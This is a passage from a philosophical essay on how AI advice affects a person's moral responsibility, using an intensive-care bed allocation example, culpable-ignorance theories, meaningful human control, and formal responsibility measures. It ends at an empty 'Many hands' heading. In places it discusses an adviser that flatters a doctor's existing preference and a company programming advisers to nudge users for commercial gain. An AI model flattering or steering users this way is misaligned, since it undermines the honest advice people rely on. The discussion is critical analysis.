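Adam followed an app's advice about his comatose father. On this view, he is fully responsible because the app was only his instrument and cannot be responsible itself.

The claim that advice can increase responsibility assumes that responsibility comes in degrees, depending on how well a person meets the conditions of the test. The group imagines a researcher choosing between five lines of experiment, each with moral implications for society. An adviser sets out the likely consequences of each and helps her assess them against several ethical frameworks. She then knows more and has deliberated better than someone who chose without help. She is therefore more to blame if she chooses badly and deserves more praise if she chooses well. The group also denies that responsibility is a fixed amount, so hers can increase without reducing anyone else's.

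The argument about Adam does not show that he is fully responsible, because a tool that cannot be blamed may still give its user a partial excuse. The group also needs the premise that a user who follows advice still knows what matters and weighs it for himself. The researcher does this, but Adam simply does what the app suggests, and the group treats his case as a misuse. By the group's own test, he should be less responsible than she is because he deliberated less. The group also accepts that a faulty product can excuse its user, since one of its examples of an involuntary act is driving a car that is out of control because of a manufacturer's error.

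The claim about the researcher also needs a qualification. A doctor who consults a colleague before a hard decision usually seems less careless than one who does not, even if both get it wrong. Advice makes the doctor who asked more blameworthy only if it contained something that should have changed her mind and she ignored it. Someone who stays ignorant to avoid blame also has a poor excuse.

### How different kinds of advice affect control

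Suppose the doctor gives the last intensive-care bed to the first patient, as the system recommends, and that this is wrong because the second patient has the stronger claim. The advice could have reached her in four ways:

- Reasons given: the screen explains that the first patient would probably live longer, that the second is in more immediate danger, and that the system gives more weight to years of life. She thinks it over and agrees.
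- Verdict only: the screen shows a name, and she accepts it as she always does.
- Flattery: she tells the system that she is inclined to choose the first patient, whom she has come to like. It praises her judgement and agrees.
- Penalty: she thinks the second patient should have the bed, but the hospital counts overrides against doctors in their appraisals, so she complies.

In *Moral Responsibility for Actions*, Fischer and Ravizza (2012) at first require the process behind guidance control to be only "weakly" responsive to reasons, meaning that the person would have acted differently given at least some good reason to. Their final version requires moderate responsiveness, so the person must also recognise reasons in a regular, intelligible pattern.

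The doctor who sees only a name would presumably refuse to follow the advice if the name belonged to a patient who had already gone home, and that is enough for weak responsiveness. But ordinary facts about the two patients make no difference to what she does, so she probably lacks moderate responsiveness. *Moral Responsibility and Motivational Mechanisms* argues that responsibility requires much more responsiveness than Fischer and Ravizza think, and by that standard her control is even more doubtful.

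Her trust may still respond to evidence that the system is reliable. That helps with medical predictions, which doctors can check against outcomes. The clinician in *Diffused responsibility* who followed advice she disagreed with could at least rely on the system's past successes. A moral ranking has no comparable record, because neither the first patient's survival nor the second's death would show whether the weighting was right.

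The doctor who receives reasons has much clearer control. She can ask whether years of life should outweigh immediate danger, and she could have refused the advice if she thought they should not. But her control depends on the quality of the explanation. Critics of Fischer and Ravizza object that their theory can hold someone responsible for acting against reasons he could not recognise. A doctor may be in that position if her screen gives a plausible explanation that omits the fact that should have changed her mind.

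*Responses to John Martin Fischer and Dana Nelkin* discusses an imaginary man called Plum. In one version of his story, someone manipulates him directly as he acts. In another, someone determines how he will turn out but intervenes only at the beginning of his life. Fischer thinks Plum can be responsible in the second case but not in the first, because when the manipulation is direct and immediate, the process that produces his action is not his own.

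Flattery is far milder than direct manipulation. The system's praise may discourage the doctor from thinking about the second patient, but she already liked the first, and the praise does not bypass her reasoning, so she keeps most of her control. Her excuse would be stronger if the company had set out to steer her. Erler and Müller (2025), in *AI AS IA*, warn that a company might program an adviser to nudge users towards choices that benefit the company or its business partners. Even then, a suspicious user could resist, whereas Plum cannot resist direct manipulation. Years of slanted advice are harder to judge because they lie between the two versions of Plum's story. Such advice does not take over any single decision, but it continues after the person has grown up.

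A penalty for overriding the system leaves the doctor responsive to reasons, because she would have given the bed to the second patient if she had faced no penalty. Any excuse must therefore rest on what she would suffer by resisting. On the Bucharest group's reading, Aristotle excused people who acted under compulsion only if they took no pleasure in the act, faced pressure no human could have resisted, and did less harm than they would have done by refusing. The threat of a poor appraisal hardly meets these conditions when a patient's life is at stake. The threat of dismissal would be a better excuse, though perhaps still not a complete one.

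Employers may still require staff to use a system. Erler and Müller compare requiring employees to wear attention-monitoring headsets with compulsory training, which most people accept. Requiring doctors to consult the ranking could be equally harmless, but requiring them to follow it takes the decision away from them, even if they still sign the form.

People can also lose control without anyone pressuring them. Gonzalez Fabre, Camacho Ibáñez and Tejedor Escobar (2020), in *Moral control and ownership in AI systems*, distinguish systems that leave moral control with people from systems that reduce or prevent it. They point out that an AI system is often a network of machines that pass information and decisions to each other and to people. In a hospital, the ranking might use a risk score from another program, and the bed-management software might have reserved the bed before the doctor looked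 at the screen. She would still give the final approval, but she might be unable to find out where in the network the patients' claims had been compared. Gonzalez Fabre and his co-authors therefore think that people must be able to trace what goes into and comes out of each machine. They leave aside who is responsible when control is lost, but sometimes someone still is, because some people give up control willingly.

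### When ignorance excuses

The doctor who sees only a name does not know how the system weighs patients. Her ignorance excuses her unless she is to blame for it, and philosophers disagree about when a person is. Wieland (2020), in *Ethics of ignorance*, contrasts two answers. Volitionists, like Zimmerman, blame her only if she was aware that she should find out more. Attributionists blame her whenever her ignorance comes from a lack of moral concern. Rudy, in *A capacitarian account of culpable ignorance*, argues that volitionists understand control too narrowly. He proposes, roughly, that a person can be to blame for something she never noticed if she had the ability and a fair opportunity to notice it.

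Suppose the system's manual explained the weighting and the doctor missed a hospital training session on it. A volitionist would blame her if she had once wondered how the ranking worked and put the thought aside, but not if the question had never occurred to her. An attributionist would hold it against her if it had never occurred to her because she was indifferent to the patients, rather than because she was exhausted after a double shift. On Rudy's view, her blameworthiness depends largely on whether she had time to read the manual or catch up on the session.

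If the company kept the weighting secret, she could not have discovered it, and all three views would probably excuse her for not knowing it. But she could have worked out that there was one, because medical facts alone cannot settle which of two people should get a scarce bed, and any ranking must therefore include a judgement about what matters more. So she has a weaker excuse for never asking about the weighting.

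Philosophers use the term "tracing" for basing responsibility for a present act on an earlier choice. *Tracing and the Epistemic Condition on Moral Responsibility* (2018) quotes the example of a man whose act followed inevitably from his character. He may still be responsible because many past choices made him the kind of man he was. Someone who now accepts an adviser's verdicts out of habit might be responsible in the same way, but only if she made the earlier choices herself and was able to foresee where they could lead. The doctor did not buy the ranking software, so her responsibility can be traced only to her own habit of accepting its rankings. The man who asks a chatbot what he owes his father chose both the adviser and the habit.

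The kind of ignorance may also matter. John did not know that the button he pressed in the gym started the treadmill, and this factual mistake kept him from realising that he was doing wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* call this "impure" ignorance, and call ignorance "pure" when a person has the facts right and is mistaken only about morality. A doctor who wrongly assumes that the system ranks patients by urgency is also mistaken about a fact, while the doctor who reads the explanation and agrees with it makes a purely moral mistake.

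Some philosophers argue that a blameless mistake about the facts excuses people in a way that a moral mistake does not. If they are right, users have less of an excuse when an adviser explains itself, which supports the Bucharest group's claim that good advice can increase responsibility. Critics of this distinction reply that people can arrive at false moral beliefs just as reasonably as false factual ones. Their reply is persuasive in the case of the intensive-care bed, because thoughtful people disagree about whether years of life matter more than urgency.

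The doctor who complies to protect her appraisal cannot plead ignorance, even if she is not certain that the ranking is wrong. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* mentions a plausible argument that lack of knowledge does not excuse someone who believes an act is wrong. The clinician in *Diffused responsibility* is a less clear case. She cannot plead ignorance if she still believed the advice was wrong when she followed it, but she may be able to if she took the system's past successes as evidence that she was mistaken.

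### Trusting a machine and trusting a friend

*Artificial Moral Agency* (Gudmunsen, 2023) quotes an example from the philosopher Alison Hills. Eleanor enjoys eating meat but realises that it raises moral issues. Instead of thinking further, she asks a friend, who says that eating meat is wrong. The friend is usually reliable, so Eleanor believes her. Many philosophers, known as pessimists, think there is something wrong with this kind of moral deference even if the friend is right. They disagree about what the problem is, and the answer determines whether a machine is a worse adviser than a friend.

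Hills thinks Eleanor lacks understanding. She might give up beef without seeing that the same reasons apply to chicken. If an act has full moral worth only when the person grasps the reasons for it, giving up meat on trust lacks full moral worth. But Eleanor asked because she wanted to do the right thing, and she chose a reliable person to ask. She seems to deserve some credit for her motive, although she deserves none for understanding why eating meat is wrong.

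Robert Howell and Andreas Mogensen think deferring to others on moral questions is a problem because moral beliefs should express a person's own character, and borrowed ones do not. Sarah McGrath and Paulina Sliwa give the more practical explanation that it is very hard to tell whose moral judgement is better than one's own. Landes and colleagues also discuss Fileva's argument that everyone has a duty to help their community work out what is right, and that people who defer leave this work to others.

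Erler and Müller conclude that considerations of autonomy are the same for human and artificial advisers. Hills's explanation implies that they are right, since Eleanor would understand no less by believing a chatbot than by believing her friend. Mogensen's implies that a machine could even be better. Giubilini and Savulescu claim that their adviser would increase autonomy because it works from the user's own principles, which a friend may not share.

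On the other explanations, deferring to a machine is worse than deferring to a friend. Eleanor has probably seen how her friend treats people and what she is prepared to give up for her convictions. She has little comparable evidence about a chatbot, which may produce an equally good defence of a view that its next version doesn't support. Many people seem to recognise this difference. Research cited by Tossell and colleagues suggests that they may rate AI advice as more capable than human advice but still consider humans more morally trustworthy. Fileva's concern is also more serious with a machine. If Eleanor's friend is wrong, other people are still thinking about meat for themselves, but if millions of people defer to the same model, too few may be left to notice its mistakes.

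Gudmunsen imagines a "Moral Decision Machine" with a database of human moral decisions that covers almost any circumstance. The machine finds a past situation that matches the present one in all relevant respects and does what the person did then. In a hostage crisis, it might copy a cautious negotiator and then, if talks fail, someone who decided to storm the building. Gudmunsen argues that the machine responds adequately to moral reasons but is not responsible for what it does, because it defers entirely to past human decisions and so lacks autonomy.

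The machine in this example defers to people. Gudmunsen suggests that many real systems, including language models, could be said to defer to the people who produced their data or trained them. If that is right, a user who defers to a chatbot relies on something that is itself deferring, and perhaps nobody has exercised moral judgement about her particular situation. Eleanor's friend, by contrast, has thought about the question, or Eleanor can at least ask her whether she has.

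Gudmunsen's argument also conflicts with the Bucharest group's conclusion. If deference undermines autonomy, and responsibility requires autonomy, then a user who simply defers is not fully responsible. But unlike the Moral Decision Machine, which can respond to moral reasons only by deferring, the doctor can judge for herself. Her failure to do so seems more like a reason to blame her than an excuse. The argument applies better to someone who has lost the ability to judge, or never had it.

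### Can people lose their moral skills?

Landes and colleagues worry that people who rely on advisers will get worse at moral judgement, as people who rely on satellite navigation lose some of their ability to find their way. They do not think new skills, such as better cooking or driving, could make up for the loss, because they consider moral skill valuable in itself, whereas map reading is valuable only because it gets people somewhere.

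This is a reasonable prediction, but the evidence comes from navigation, not ethics. Landes and colleagues also mention research in which professional players of the board game Go improved after observing how AI plays. An adviser might similarly show people moral considerations they had missed. But Go players can tell from their wins and losses whether they have improved, while someone whose moral judgement is getting worse has no such test and may feel more confident than before.

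Some skills can be lost without regret. Erler and Müller imagine Theodore, who would rather not learn about investing and lets a trusted adviser, human or artificial, manage his savings. He does nothing wrong. They think it would be different if he deferred to a device on serious moral choices and could defend them only by repeating what it had said, because he would have failed to develop an important part of himself.

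One reply is that the adviser has become part of Theodore's mind. On the extended mind thesis, an external object can belong to a person's mind if it is reliably available and he accepts what it provides more or less automatically. Theodore would then be reasoning about ethics whenever the adviser does. Erler and Müller note that the thesis is controversial. It also has the strange implication that the less Theodore questions the advice, the stronger the case for counting it as his own thinking.

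They put more weight on people's ability to override advice, or to follow it only after considering the reasons. The Bucharest group gives the modest example of existing apps for separated parents that flag emotionally charged phrases in a message and give the writer time to reconsider before sending it. The parent still has to decide what to say. Someone who uses such an app for years might become more careful or might come to rely on the warnings, and only a long-term study could show which is more common.

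Any loss of skill would also affect responsibility for later choices. A doctor who knowingly let her judgement decline could be responsible for the results by tracing, because they stem from her earlier choice. This reasoning does not apply in the same way to a trainee who may never have acquired the skill because her hospital has required her to follow the ranking since her first day.

### Credit for good choices

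Suppose instead that the ranking was right and the doctor made the best choice. The Bucharest group holds that good advice increases praise for a good choice as much as it increases blame for a bad one. This is plausible for the researcher, who used the advice to think, but it does not hold for a doctor who accepts whatever name she sees. She may deserve blame for a bad choice just because she could and should have considered the reasons, but she deserves credit for good judgement only if she actually considered them. She can therefore be to blame when the ranking is wrong and deserve little praise when it is right.

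People also deserve credit for acting, not just for good judgement. If the man who promised to share his father's care keeps the promise because a chatbot told him to, he may not have worked out what he owed his sister, but he still deserves credit for giving up his evenings. John Danaher has warned that AI assistance may weaken the link between what people choose and what happens, and so make their achievements less their own. This warning applies mainly when the difficult part is deciding what to do, rather than doing it.

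Asking for advice can itself be admirable. A doctor who knows she has grown fond of one of two patients, and asks a system for arguments in favor of the other, deserves more credit than one who trusts her own impartiality. She still deserves credit for asking if the system's answer flatters her.

### Four doctors, four verdicts

The views disagree about the four doctors who wrongly gave the bed to the first patient:

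| How the advice reached the doctor | Bucharest group | Reasons-responsiveness | Culpable ignorance | Critics of deference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons given | Fully responsible, perhaps more than without advice | In control | No factual excuse; a moral mistake may or may not excuse her | She did not defer, because she weighed the reasons |
| Verdict only | Fully responsible, though the test itself suggests less | Control doubtful | Excused, unless she is to blame for not asking | She deferred, and would deserve little credit even if the choice were right |
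| Flattery | Fully responsible | Mostly in control; less so if the company meant to steer her | Depends on whether she should have distrusted the praise | She hardly deferred, because the view was already hers |
| Penalty | Responsible, unless the pressure amounts to coercion | In control, but the cost of resisting may reduce blame | No excuse, because she believed it was wrong | She obeyed without adopting the system's view |

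On most of these views, the doctor who feared for her appraisal is the most to blame, because she knew what she was doing and could have done otherwise. Yet she was the only one of the four who judged the case correctly. She failed because she lacked courage, so better advice would not have helped her.

The views differ most about the doctor who sees only a name. She probably bears some responsibility, because she never asked how a machine chose between two people. But she bears less than the doctor who read the reasons and agreed, because she could not have discovered the weighting she applied. Her responsibility also depends on the conditions on the ward. She has a real chance to question the ranking if she has half an hour and a colleague to telephone, but may have almost none if she has ninety seconds and two failing patients.

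## Measuring how much control the person kept

The doctor who signs for the bed has formal authority over it whether she had half an hour or ninety seconds to decide, so her signature is poor evidence of control. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) likewise argues that someone who uses AI at work can remain responsible for the final decision while the system changes what she pays attention to and how confident she feels. Philosophers have tried to say what real control requires, and engineers and computer scientists have tried to measure a person's contribution.

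### Tracking and tracing

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons. Many governments and campaigners agreed that humans should keep such control over the use of force, but nobody had a detailed theory of it. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) proposed one by extending Fischer and Ravizza's guidance control from a single mind to people and machines that act together. It set two necessary conditions for meaningful human control, tracking and tracing.

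Tracking requires the whole decision-making system, including the people, the interface and the software, to respond to the relevant human moral reasons and to the facts that bear on them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate failure with an image classifier that seemed to tell wolves from huskies perfectly but relied on snow in the background, so it would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf. Ranking software could fail in the same way. If patients with long medical records happened to do well in the past, the software might favour long records, and its rankings would then match a careful doctor's in most cases for a reason no doctor would accept. To detect this, someone would have to change the facts of a case one at a time and see which changes alter the ranking.

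Because the condition applies to the doctor and the software together, an attentive doctor can make up for a defective adviser. If the software fails to account for something important and she overrules it for that reason, the two together have still tracked the reason. If she accepts every name on the screen, the two are only as responsive to reasons as the software is.

The condition does not specify whose reasons the system should track. They could be the operator's, the designers' or the legislators', as long as they are human and relevant. In the intensive-care case, the software faithfully applied the company's weighting, so whether it met the condition depends on whether a company's view about years of life should count in a hospital. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that people can agree on the condition but disagree about whether a particular system meets it. They also accept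 that someone can have meaningful control and still act wrongly. For example, a commander who knows that a weapon cannot comply with the laws of war, and uses it for an unlawful attack anyway, has meaningful control over it.

Tracing requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to meet two requirements. That person must be in a position to understand what the system can do and what effects it may have, and also that others may justifiably hold them responsible for those effects. Suppose a weapon's programmers know its limits but assume that the commanders will answer for its use, while the commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate what the weapon can do. The tracing condition is not met, because each group meets only one requirement.

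The ward may be in much the same position. The company's engineers knew about the weighting but may have thought its effects were the hospital's concern. The doctor knows the family will expect an explanation from her, but she has never seen the weighting. To satisfy the tracing condition, it would have been enough for one senior clinician to study the weighting before the hospital bought the software and to accept responsibility for using it. Private use of a chatbot can fail the condition for similar reasons. The man who asks what he owes his father knows the decision is his, but he has little idea which way the chatbot leans. Its developer can measure the lean but may not consider his decision its concern.

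A hospital can use these conditions to decide what to look for, but not to determine how much of a decision was the doctor's own. Three measures are meant to determine this, fully or in part. All the numbers in the worked examples below are invented.

### How well does the advice predict the decision?

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, measure the part of an outcome that the machine does not account for. They use entropy, which expresses uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a foregone conclusion has an entropy of 0. In their general definition, the human share is the uncertainty about the final action that remains once everything in the automated system is known, divided by the total uncertainty about that action. "Everything" covers the information the system gathered, its analysis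 and the action it selected. If the system contributes only a recommendation, Y, and the person always makes the decision, Z, the definition reduces to:

Human share = H(Z given Y) / H(Z)

Suppose a doctor decides many cases between two patients. She chooses each patient half the time, so H(Z) is 1 bit. Whichever patient the software recommends, she agrees 90% of the time. The uncertainty that remains once the recommendation is known is −0.9 × log₂(0.9) − 0.1 × log₂(0.1), or about 0.47 bits, so her share of the responsibility is 0.47. If she agreed 99% of the time, it would be 0.08. Disagreeing in a tenth of cases gives her nearly half of the responsibility because entropy measures how hard her decisions are to predict, and even a few disagreements make them much harder to predict.

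Douer and Meyer applied the model to a weapon that classifies objects as targets or non-targets and an operator who decides whether to fire. They calculated what a perfectly rational operator would do. If the machine was more than twice as sensitive as the operator to the difference between targets and other objects, the operator's share fell below 20%. They concluded that simply demanding a human in the loop can be misleading, because the human may have almost no influence.

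Another of their results is more relevant to moral advice. When the operator and the machine's designers differed widely on how bad each possible mistake would be, the rational operator relied on the machine less. Her share rose from under 10% to between 40% and 50%, even though the machine was three times as sensitive as she was. A doctor who knew that the software gave more weight to years of life than she did would have the same reason to depart from its advice. But the calculation assumes that the operator knows how the machine performs and where it sets its threshold, and a doctor lacks that kind of knowledge when the weighting is hidden.

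The measure has a serious flaw as a test of control. Another doctor, who writes down her choice before she looks at the screen and never changes it, would score 0.08 if her choices matched the recommendations 99% of the time. An obedient doctor with the same record would get the same score, because the formula uses only the recommendations and decisions. In one sense the first doctor's score is correct, since Douer and Meyer set out to measure the human's *unique* contribution and the hospital would have got nearly the same decisions without her. But a person can be dispensable and still be in control. In Frankfurt's example, Jones acts on his own even though Black would have made sure of the same result.

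The measure can also overstate control. A doctor who decides by tossing a coin scores 1, because her choice can't be predicted from the advice, even though she isn't responding to any reasons.

To calculate the share, a hospital would need a long record of recommendations and decisions made under stable conditions. If the doctor gradually came to trust the software, a single figure for the whole period would be misleading. The formula also cannot score a single decision about one bed. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (Douer and Meyer, 2023) therefore added measures for single events. One compares the person's estimate with the estimates she would have reached from her own information alone and from the system's alone. She scores 0 if her estimate matches the one based on the system's information, 1 if it matches the one based on her own, and 0.5 if the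 two sources agree.

The doctor who agreed independently would therefore score 0.5 instead of almost zero. (If the advice left her estimate unchanged, the formula would divide zero by zero, so the 0.5 would have to be set by convention.) This partly repairs the flaw, but the hospital would have to know what she believed before she saw the screen. Another limitation is that the estimates concern facts, such as each patient's chance of survival, and the doctors in the intensive-care case may agree on all of those.

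Another of the 2023 measures rates how reasonable an action was by comparing its expected value with that of the best available action. To use it on the ward, someone would have to decide how much a year of life is worth compared with relief from immediate danger, which is the same moral question the doctor faced.

Asking people how responsible they feel cannot replace these measurements. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) reports experiments in which participants' sense of responsibility did not depend mainly on how much they had contributed.

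### Would different advice have changed the decision?

Researchers can tell the obedient doctor from the independent one by changing the advice. Suppose they give 200 doctors the same simulated case. A randomly chosen half read advice to give the bed to the first patient, and the rest read advice to give it to the second. In the first group, 70% choose the first patient, compared with 40% in the second group.

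Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, show how to use such figures to estimate the "probability of necessity", which is the probability that an outcome would not have happened without a particular cause, given that both occurred. The calculation is simple if advice never leads anyone to do the opposite. Of the 100 doctors advised to choose the first patient, 70 did so. Judging by the other group, about 40 of those 70 would have chosen him even if advised against it. The remaining 30 chose him because of the advice, so the probability of necessity is 30 out of 70, or about 43%.

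The assumption may be wrong, because some people may dislike taking moral advice from a computer so much that they do the opposite. Without it, the same results fit any figure from 43% to 86%. At 86%, 60 of the 100 doctors would follow whatever advice they got, 10 would choose the first patient regardless, and 30 would always defy the advice. Such a group is unlikely, but the experiment cannot rule it out.

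The 43% also comes from comparing one recommendation with the opposite one, rather than with no advice. If 55% of doctors chose the first patient without advice, then on the same assumption only 21% of those who followed the recommendation would have chosen differently without it. Measuring the effect of the adviser itself therefore requires a group that receives no advice, like the control groups in Wolff's first experiment and in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026).

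Results from an experiment may not apply to people who choose to ask for advice. Tian and Pearl use a made-up lawsuit about a drug to show how large the error can be. In an experiment, 16 out of 1,000 patients assigned the drug died, compared with 14 out of 1,000 without it. These figures alone suggest only a 12.5% chance that a patient who took the drug and died would have survived without it. But among patients who decided for themselves, 2 out of 1,000 takers and 28 out of 1,000 non-takers died. At the experiment's death rate without the drug, about 28 of these 2,000 patients would have died if nobody had taken it. The deaths among non-takers already account for all 28, so the drug must have killed both takers who died. Similarly, people who seek out a chatbot's moral advice may be much easier or much harder to influence than participants assigned to receive it.

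A hospital could hardly randomise advice about real patients, so the data would have to come from simulated cases, where no lives are at risk. The result would also be an average, so it could not show whether a particular doctor was among the 43%.

Even a perfect experiment of this kind measures influence, not loss of control. The 43% includes both doctors who changed their minds because they saw that a good argument was right and doctors who followed the advice because of the name attached to it. A stubborn doctor who ignores every argument is not counted, but that hardly shows she has better control. To separate these cases, researchers would have to vary the reasons as well as the recommendation. If bad arguments moved doctors as much as good ones, the doctors were probably not responding to the quality of the reasons.

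### How much else would have had to change?

Several people often share a decision. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, define a factor's degree of responsibility for an outcome as 1/(1 + k), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed to make the outcome depend on that factor. A factor that was not a cause scores 0. In their example, a candidate wins an election by 11 votes to 0. Five other voters would have had to switch before any one vote became decisive, so each voter scores 1/6. If the candidate had won by 6 votes to 5, each of the six voters in the majority would have scored 1.

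Suppose a committee of three consultants votes 3–0 to give the last bed to the first patient. No single vote is decisive. If one member had voted differently, the result would have been 2–1 and each of the other two votes would have been decisive, so k is 1 and each member scores 1/2. But if all three simply followed the software, a different recommendation would have changed all three votes and therefore the outcome. Nothing else would have had to change, so k is 0 and the advice scores 1.

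This shows that three apparently independent judgements had a single source, which cannot be seen from the votes alone. But the scores are not shares of a whole. The scores for the three members and the advice add up to 2.5, and if a different weighting would have reversed the recommendation, the weighting also scores 1. So a member's score of 1/2 does not mean that the other half belongs to somebody else.

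The measure can also miss differences in power. Suppose the software's recommendation stands unless the head of the unit and at least one of two consultants reject it, and all three accept it. Each scores 1/2, because one other person would also have had to object. But the head could have overturned the recommendation with either consultant, while the two consultants together could not have done so without her. *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) criticises the measure for ignoring such differences and proposes the Shapley value, a method from game theory that averages how often each person's contribution is decisive. By that method, the head's share of responsibility is 2/3 and each consultant's is 1/6.

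Both calculations can be done without statistics, but they require a complete account of how the decision depended on each factor. An inquiry could easily reconstruct the voting rule, but would find it much harder to establish that all three consultants would have followed the opposite recommendation. A randomised experiment could only show how often people like them do so.

The three measures can give quite different results for the same doctor. In the table below, each imaginary doctor decides many cases on her own, and the recommendations are evenly split between the two patients.

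| Doctor | Human share | Would opposite advice have changed her choice? | Advice's degree of responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always obeys the software | 0 | Yes | 1 |
| Decides before looking, and always happens to agree | 0 | No | 0 |
| Always does the opposite of the advice | 0 | Yes | 1 |
| Tosses a coin | 1 | No | 0 |

One test is to change the software's advice and see whether the doctor's decision changes. This distinguishes a doctor who decides independently from one who always obeys, but not from one who tosses a coin, since the advice affects neither of them. A doctor who defies every recommendation gets the same result as one who obeys, because the software determines what both do.

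### Why none of them measures blame

The doctor who gave the bed to the wrong patient to protect her appraisal would score the same on all three measures as someone who simply obeys the machine. If she always complied, her share would be 0, opposite advice would have changed her choice, and the advice would score 1. Yet she believed the ranking was wrong, so she is probably more to blame than a colleague who trusted it. The same problem arises in a large committee. In a vote of 1,001 to 0, each voter scores only 1/501, but a thousand other votes do not make someone who knowingly votes for an injustice almost innocent.

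Chockler and Halpern distinguish degree of responsibility from "degree of blame", which is a person's expected degree of responsibility given what she believed before she acted. In their example, ten marksmen shoot a prisoner. Only one has live bullets, and none of them knows which. The marksman with live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the death and the others have 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10. *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems* (2023) also combines a causal model with a description of the agent's beliefs.

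This brings the epistemic condition into the calculation, but someone still has to decide which beliefs it is fair to use. Chockler and Halpern describe a doctor who prescribes a drug without knowing that it is dangerous for people with high blood pressure. Her degree of blame is 0 if the calculation uses what she believed, and quite high if it uses what she should have known. In the ward example, the result would depend on whether the doctor should have asked about the weighting. Chockler and Halpern also say that their definitions leave out intentions and the alternatives open to the agent, both of which seem necessary for moral judgement.

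Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024), in *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, try to build some of these standards into the measure. They compare a system in which an AI decides the cases it is confident about and passes the rest to a human with one in which humans decide everything. If people alone would be wrong in 5% of cases and the combined system in 8%, introducing the combined system has a blameworthiness of 0.03, which they then reduce according to how much time or money it saves. They hold the human responsible for a particular mistake only if the AI passed the case on and a human deciding alone would also have made the mistake. Otherwise, responsibility goes to the AI and whoever designed the rule for passing cases on.

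This measure has the advantage of including a designer, whom the other measures can easily leave out. But it requires an agreed standard for what counts as a wrong decision, and the dispute about the bed is over that standard. It also assigns responsibility to the AI, which probably cannot be morally responsible for anything. Finally, the discount assumes without argument that a saving should reduce someone's blame for a death, which is itself a moral question.

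People's judgments of responsibility can also differ from these measurements. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) reports four studies in which 1,801 participants judged morally serious mistakes by teams where it was unclear who was responsible. They held a human more responsible if the other team member was an AI than if it was another human, even when they imagined themselves in the team, apparently because they saw the AI as less autonomous. The small difference that Leib and colleagues found between AI and human advisers is in the same direction. It appeared after both generous and selfish advice, but only when the person had followed it. People could therefore blame a doctor more because she worked with an AI, even if it left her very little to decide.

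All these measures concern the people who make or shape the decision. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* argues that the central question is instead whether the person subject to a decision can understand it, question it and help reshape it. The second patient had no chance to do this, and would have had none even if the doctor had scored higher.

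## Dividing responsibility among developers, deploying organisations and users

A score for the doctor's contribution leaves out the people who decided, perhaps years earlier, what the software would prioritise. The company, the hospital and the doctor all had some control over who got the last intensive-care bed, but they controlled different parts of the decision at different times.

### Who controls what

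Nyholm's five dimensions of control show roughly how an adviser's developer, deployer and user divide control. The table assumes that a hospital licenses the adviser and a doctor consults it.

| Dimension of control | Developer | Deployer | User |
|---|---|---|---|
| The adviser follows their values or instructions | Sets its default values and the limits on changing them | Can adapt it within those limits | Can state her own values, if the system accepts them |
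| They understand it | Knows how it built and tested the adviser, but may not know why it gave a particular answer | Knows what the developer discloses and what its own tests reveal | Sees the answer and any reasons that come with it |
| They can monitor it | Can look for patterns across all customers, if it collects the data | Can compare recommendations with decisions and outcomes | Sees only her own cases |
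| They can intervene | Rarely in a single case | Can require a second opinion or set the rules for overrides | Can question or reject any recommendation, unless her employer forbids it |
| They can change or stop it | Can retrain or withdraw it | Can switch it off or change supplier | Can stop using it in private life, but perhaps not at work |

The developer has the most control over what the adviser tends to recommend and the least over what happens to a particular patient. The doctor is in the opposite position. Only the hospital deals with both the developer and the patients, so it is best placed to notice when the values built into the adviser do not suit the ward.

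A man who asks a chatbot what he owes his father has no hospital to question the developer for him. If he uses the developer's own app, the developer is also the deployer, so no separate organisation has questioned it on his behalf. But no employer will penalise him for ignoring the advice.

Developers of general chatbots now publish some of the values they try to build in. In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to be wary of promoting its own views and to respect people's right to reach their own conclusions. In 2025 editions of its Model Spec, OpenAI told its models to describe the relevant norms and perspectives on most moral questions without taking a stance, but to state clearly that violations of fundamental human rights are wrong. OpenAI also ranks its own rules above the instructions of businesses that build on its models, and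 those businesses' instructions above the user's.

These documents are good evidence that developers try to control how their models handle moral questions, so a company that has written such rules can hardly claim that its chatbot's moral outlook is an accident. The documents are weaker evidence of how the models behave, because training may not produce what the company intended. Publishing them also gives users a chance, which nobody on the ward had, to learn which moral views an adviser is supposed to favour.

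### Matthias's argument for a gap

The idea of a responsibility gap goes back to Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004), which begins with the usual way of dividing responsibility for a machine. The operator learns from the manual what the machine will do, and by using it accordingly takes over both control of it and responsibility for it. Someone who burns down his house with a candle is at fault himself, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because nobody expects a candle to do that.

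Machines that learn while in use upset this arrangement. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in its building and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so he misses an important meeting. The lift has changed its own settings since it left the factory, so the manufacturer could not have predicted the delay, and nobody in the building chose it. A machine that learns by trial and error will inevitably make some errors. Matthias thinks it is unjust to blame people for what they could not control and unrealistic to give up such machines, so society has to find a new way to deal with harm for which nobody is responsible.

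This proves less than it seems to. A drug company cannot predict which patients will suffer a rare side effect, but it can measure how often the effect occurs, and people hold it responsible for testing the drug and warning doctors. Matthias replies that statistics are no guarantee against errors. He is right, but he also concedes that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without a proper warning. The same applies to advisers, because a developer can measure how often its chatbot flatters people even if it cannot predict what the chatbot will tell one man about his father.

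The argument fits the ranking software even less well, because the company knew about the weighting the software applied. A responsibility gap would be more plausible if the software had learned its weighting from thousands of old cases and nobody had noticed.

### Many hands

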